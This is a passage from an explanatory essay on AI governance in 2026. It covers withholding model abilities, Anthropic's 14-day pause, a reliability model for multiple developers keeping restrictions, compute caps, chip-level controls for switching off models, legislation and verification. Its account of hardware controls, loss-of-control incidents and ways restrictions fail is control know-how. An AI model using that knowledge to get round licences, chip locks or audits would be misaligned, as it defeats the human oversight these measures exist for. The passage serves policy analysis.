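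The arrangement was still in place in November, when version 5.2 came out. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos through recently expanded verification programmes. So the restriction on the public had lasted five months in a very competitive market, though the group exempt from it had grown.

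This restriction withholds an ability from users, but the model still has it. A Fable customer who gets a weaker answer about hacking is still using a system that includes a model with excellent hacking skills. Like Rathi and Radford's idea of keeping a complete model for trusted users, the restriction guards against malicious customers but not against the model itself. The model has the same abilities under either product name, so anyone who stole its weights would have both products.

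### A two-week wait

Another of Anthropic's restrictions does apply to the model. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future AI systems more capable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published this commitment on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and Häggström (2026) quotes it in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Amodei had written in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom".

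In the terms used earlier, this withholds a permission, because the new model can do AI research from its first day but the company chooses not to let it. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and wants the law to require a longer wait from every frontier developer. In *AI*, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days and adds that Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

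Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds a 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that once AI starts improving itself, it will need six more generations of Claude models to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. Even these figures probably overstate the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

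Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, raises a different objection in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The group argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so one company or country probably can't provide the time alone. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international deal. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

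### Eight developers

Suppose that eight developers could build a system with some dangerous ability, that all of them have decided to withhold it, and that each has a 90% chance of keeping to the decision in any given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all eight keep to it for *t* years is:

*P* = (0.9⁸)*ᵗ*

The chance that all eight last is 43% for one year and 8% for three years. For a 90% chance of all eight lasting three years, each would have to be about 99.6% reliable every year.

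One developer that grants the ability is enough to defeat the purpose of the restriction, because people want no uncontrollable AI at all. The other seven systems remain as safe as they were, but if that developer publishes its model's weights, or others train a copy on the model's answers, the ability may soon be available to everyone.

The 90% figure is invented, and real developers are not independent. They watch the same competitors, sell to the same customers and answer to some of the same governments. A shared rule could help a great deal. If all eight withhold the ability because of one well-enforced law, and the law has a 90% chance of surviving each year, the restriction has a 90% chance of lasting one year and a 73% chance of lasting three. But a repeal would free all eight developers from the restriction at once.

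If each developer's average chance of keeping the restriction stays the same, shared pressure makes it more likely that all of them keep it in a given year, because failures cluster in the bad years. Imagine that four years in five are calm, and each of eight developers then has a 98% chance of keeping the restriction. In the fifth year, a race lowers that chance to 58%. Each developer's average is still 90%, but the chance that all eight keep the restriction for a year rises from 43% to 68%. In a race year, though, at least one developer almost certainly drops the restriction, and on average more than three do. If competition also makes calm years rarer, the average falls and the advantage disappears.

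Developers may also copy whoever gives in first. Copying doesn't change the 0.43, since it can begin only after somebody has dropped the restriction, but it does reduce how many developers keep the restriction afterwards. A company that would have kept its promise for ten years may abandon it within a month of losing customers to a rival that broke its own. A rule that quickly punishes the first developer to give in could therefore be more useful than one that makes every developer slightly more careful.

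### Limits on computation

One way to bind every developer is to limit something they all need. Anthony Aguirre proposes two caps on computing power in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. No model's output could depend on more than 10²⁷ operations in total, and no system could run faster than 10²⁰ operations a second. Governments could adjust both caps. Developers would also have to report their computing use once a model passes 10²⁵ operations or 10¹⁸ a second.

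Aguirre chose computation because it is much easier to control than software. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and the chips can contain security features like those that lock a stolen phone. A chip could stop working outside an approved location, or connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could also require a licence that covers a fixed number of operations, so a regulator could switch off a model by not renewing the licence.

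These caps would restrict abilities only indirectly. Aguirre calls computation a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and expects the caps to stop a runaway superintelligence but not every dangerous system. At the proposed level, they would stop very little today. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than a tenth of the cap.

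The gap will widen as methods improve. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, after three years a developer under the same cap could build what would once have taken 27 times as much computation. Aguirre accepts that the caps might have to be lowered over time, or might become largely irrelevant.

Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, add that a growing share of progress happens after training. A model can gain ability by thinking for longer, running in a better scaffold, or working with data that its developer never had. In one case they cite, an open model with 4 billion parameters matched o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI, by combining many attempts at an answer. They also cite research in which specialised data helped as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training computation.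 Aguirre's caps partly address this, because they apply to running a model as well as training it, but they don't cover scaffolds or data.

Aguirre's plan would also make developers liable for any harm caused by a system that combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence, even if nobody had been careless. Executives could in some cases face criminal charges. The developer of a system that clearly lacked one of the three would face ordinary liability, under which a victim usually has to prove fault. Companies would therefore have a financial reason to leave out one of the three, and to keep it out for as long as they sold the product.

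### Bills, laws and pledges

By December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator, set up tests and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It comes closest of the three to restricting abilities, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

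State laws have made more progress by requiring less, and a company can comply with the three described here without withholding any abilities from its AI systems. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Stix and colleagues note that these incidents include loss of control. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

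Six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which is also voluntary, in November. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but it sets no common limits on risk, The Next Web notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

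| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's computation caps | Proposal | Abilities, indirectly, once models come near the caps |
| Aguirre's liability rules | Proposal | Neither, but they reward developers for leaving out an ability or independent action |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Abilities, if the government limits their growth, and access, if it blocks a model |
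| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Access, since a model would need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Access, if the government blocks a model |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | In force or about to be | Neither |
| White House Accord and Paris Call | Voluntary | Neither |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Voluntary | Access, for two weeks |

Measures in the "neither" rows can still help a restriction last. If a company's published framework says it withholds some ability, an auditor can check the claim, and anyone can see if next year's framework leaves it out. That might raise a developer's yearly reliability from 90% to a higher figure, but only if the company makes the promise in the first place.

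### Cost, power and proof

Withholding an ability from everyone also denies everyone its benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If that is even roughly right, a long delay in medically useful abilities would lead to many deaths. Supporters of withholding can point out that narrow systems such as AlphaFold would still be legal under a scheme like Aguirre's, but this answer is weaker for advances that depend more on general ability and independent experiments.

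Restrictions can also concentrate power. Anthropic decides which organisations are trustworthy enough for Mythos, and those organisations get better tools than everybody else. The company always has the unrestricted model. A regulator who could switch off chips by withholding a licence would have even more power, and a government might be tempted to use it against critics or foreign competitors. Aguirre replies that the scheme would place requirements on only a few large companies, and that the software could be open to inspection. The regulator would see how much computation a cluster used, but not its data or models. This reply addresses surveillance better than it addresses the regulator's power to switch off chips.

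Verification may be the hardest problem, especially between rival countries. Aguirre's plan requires at least the United States and China to decide separately against building superintelligence, then agree on a way to check each other. Large clusters of chips are fairly easy to check, unlike small ones. Maiwald and colleagues restored what a filter had kept from their largest protein model using at most 24 exaFLOPs, about 400,000 times less than the level at which Aguirre would have developers start reporting. The total would still be far below that level if it included the model's original training.

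One of the chip features, *attested training*, might help more with filtering. The hardware produces cryptographic proof that a developer trained a model with a particular program, data set and amount of computation. A company could use this to prove to a rival or a foreign government that it trained only on text that had passed an agreed filter. The proof wouldn't show that the filter had caught everything, or that nobody had later fine-tuned a copy of the model on chips without the feature.
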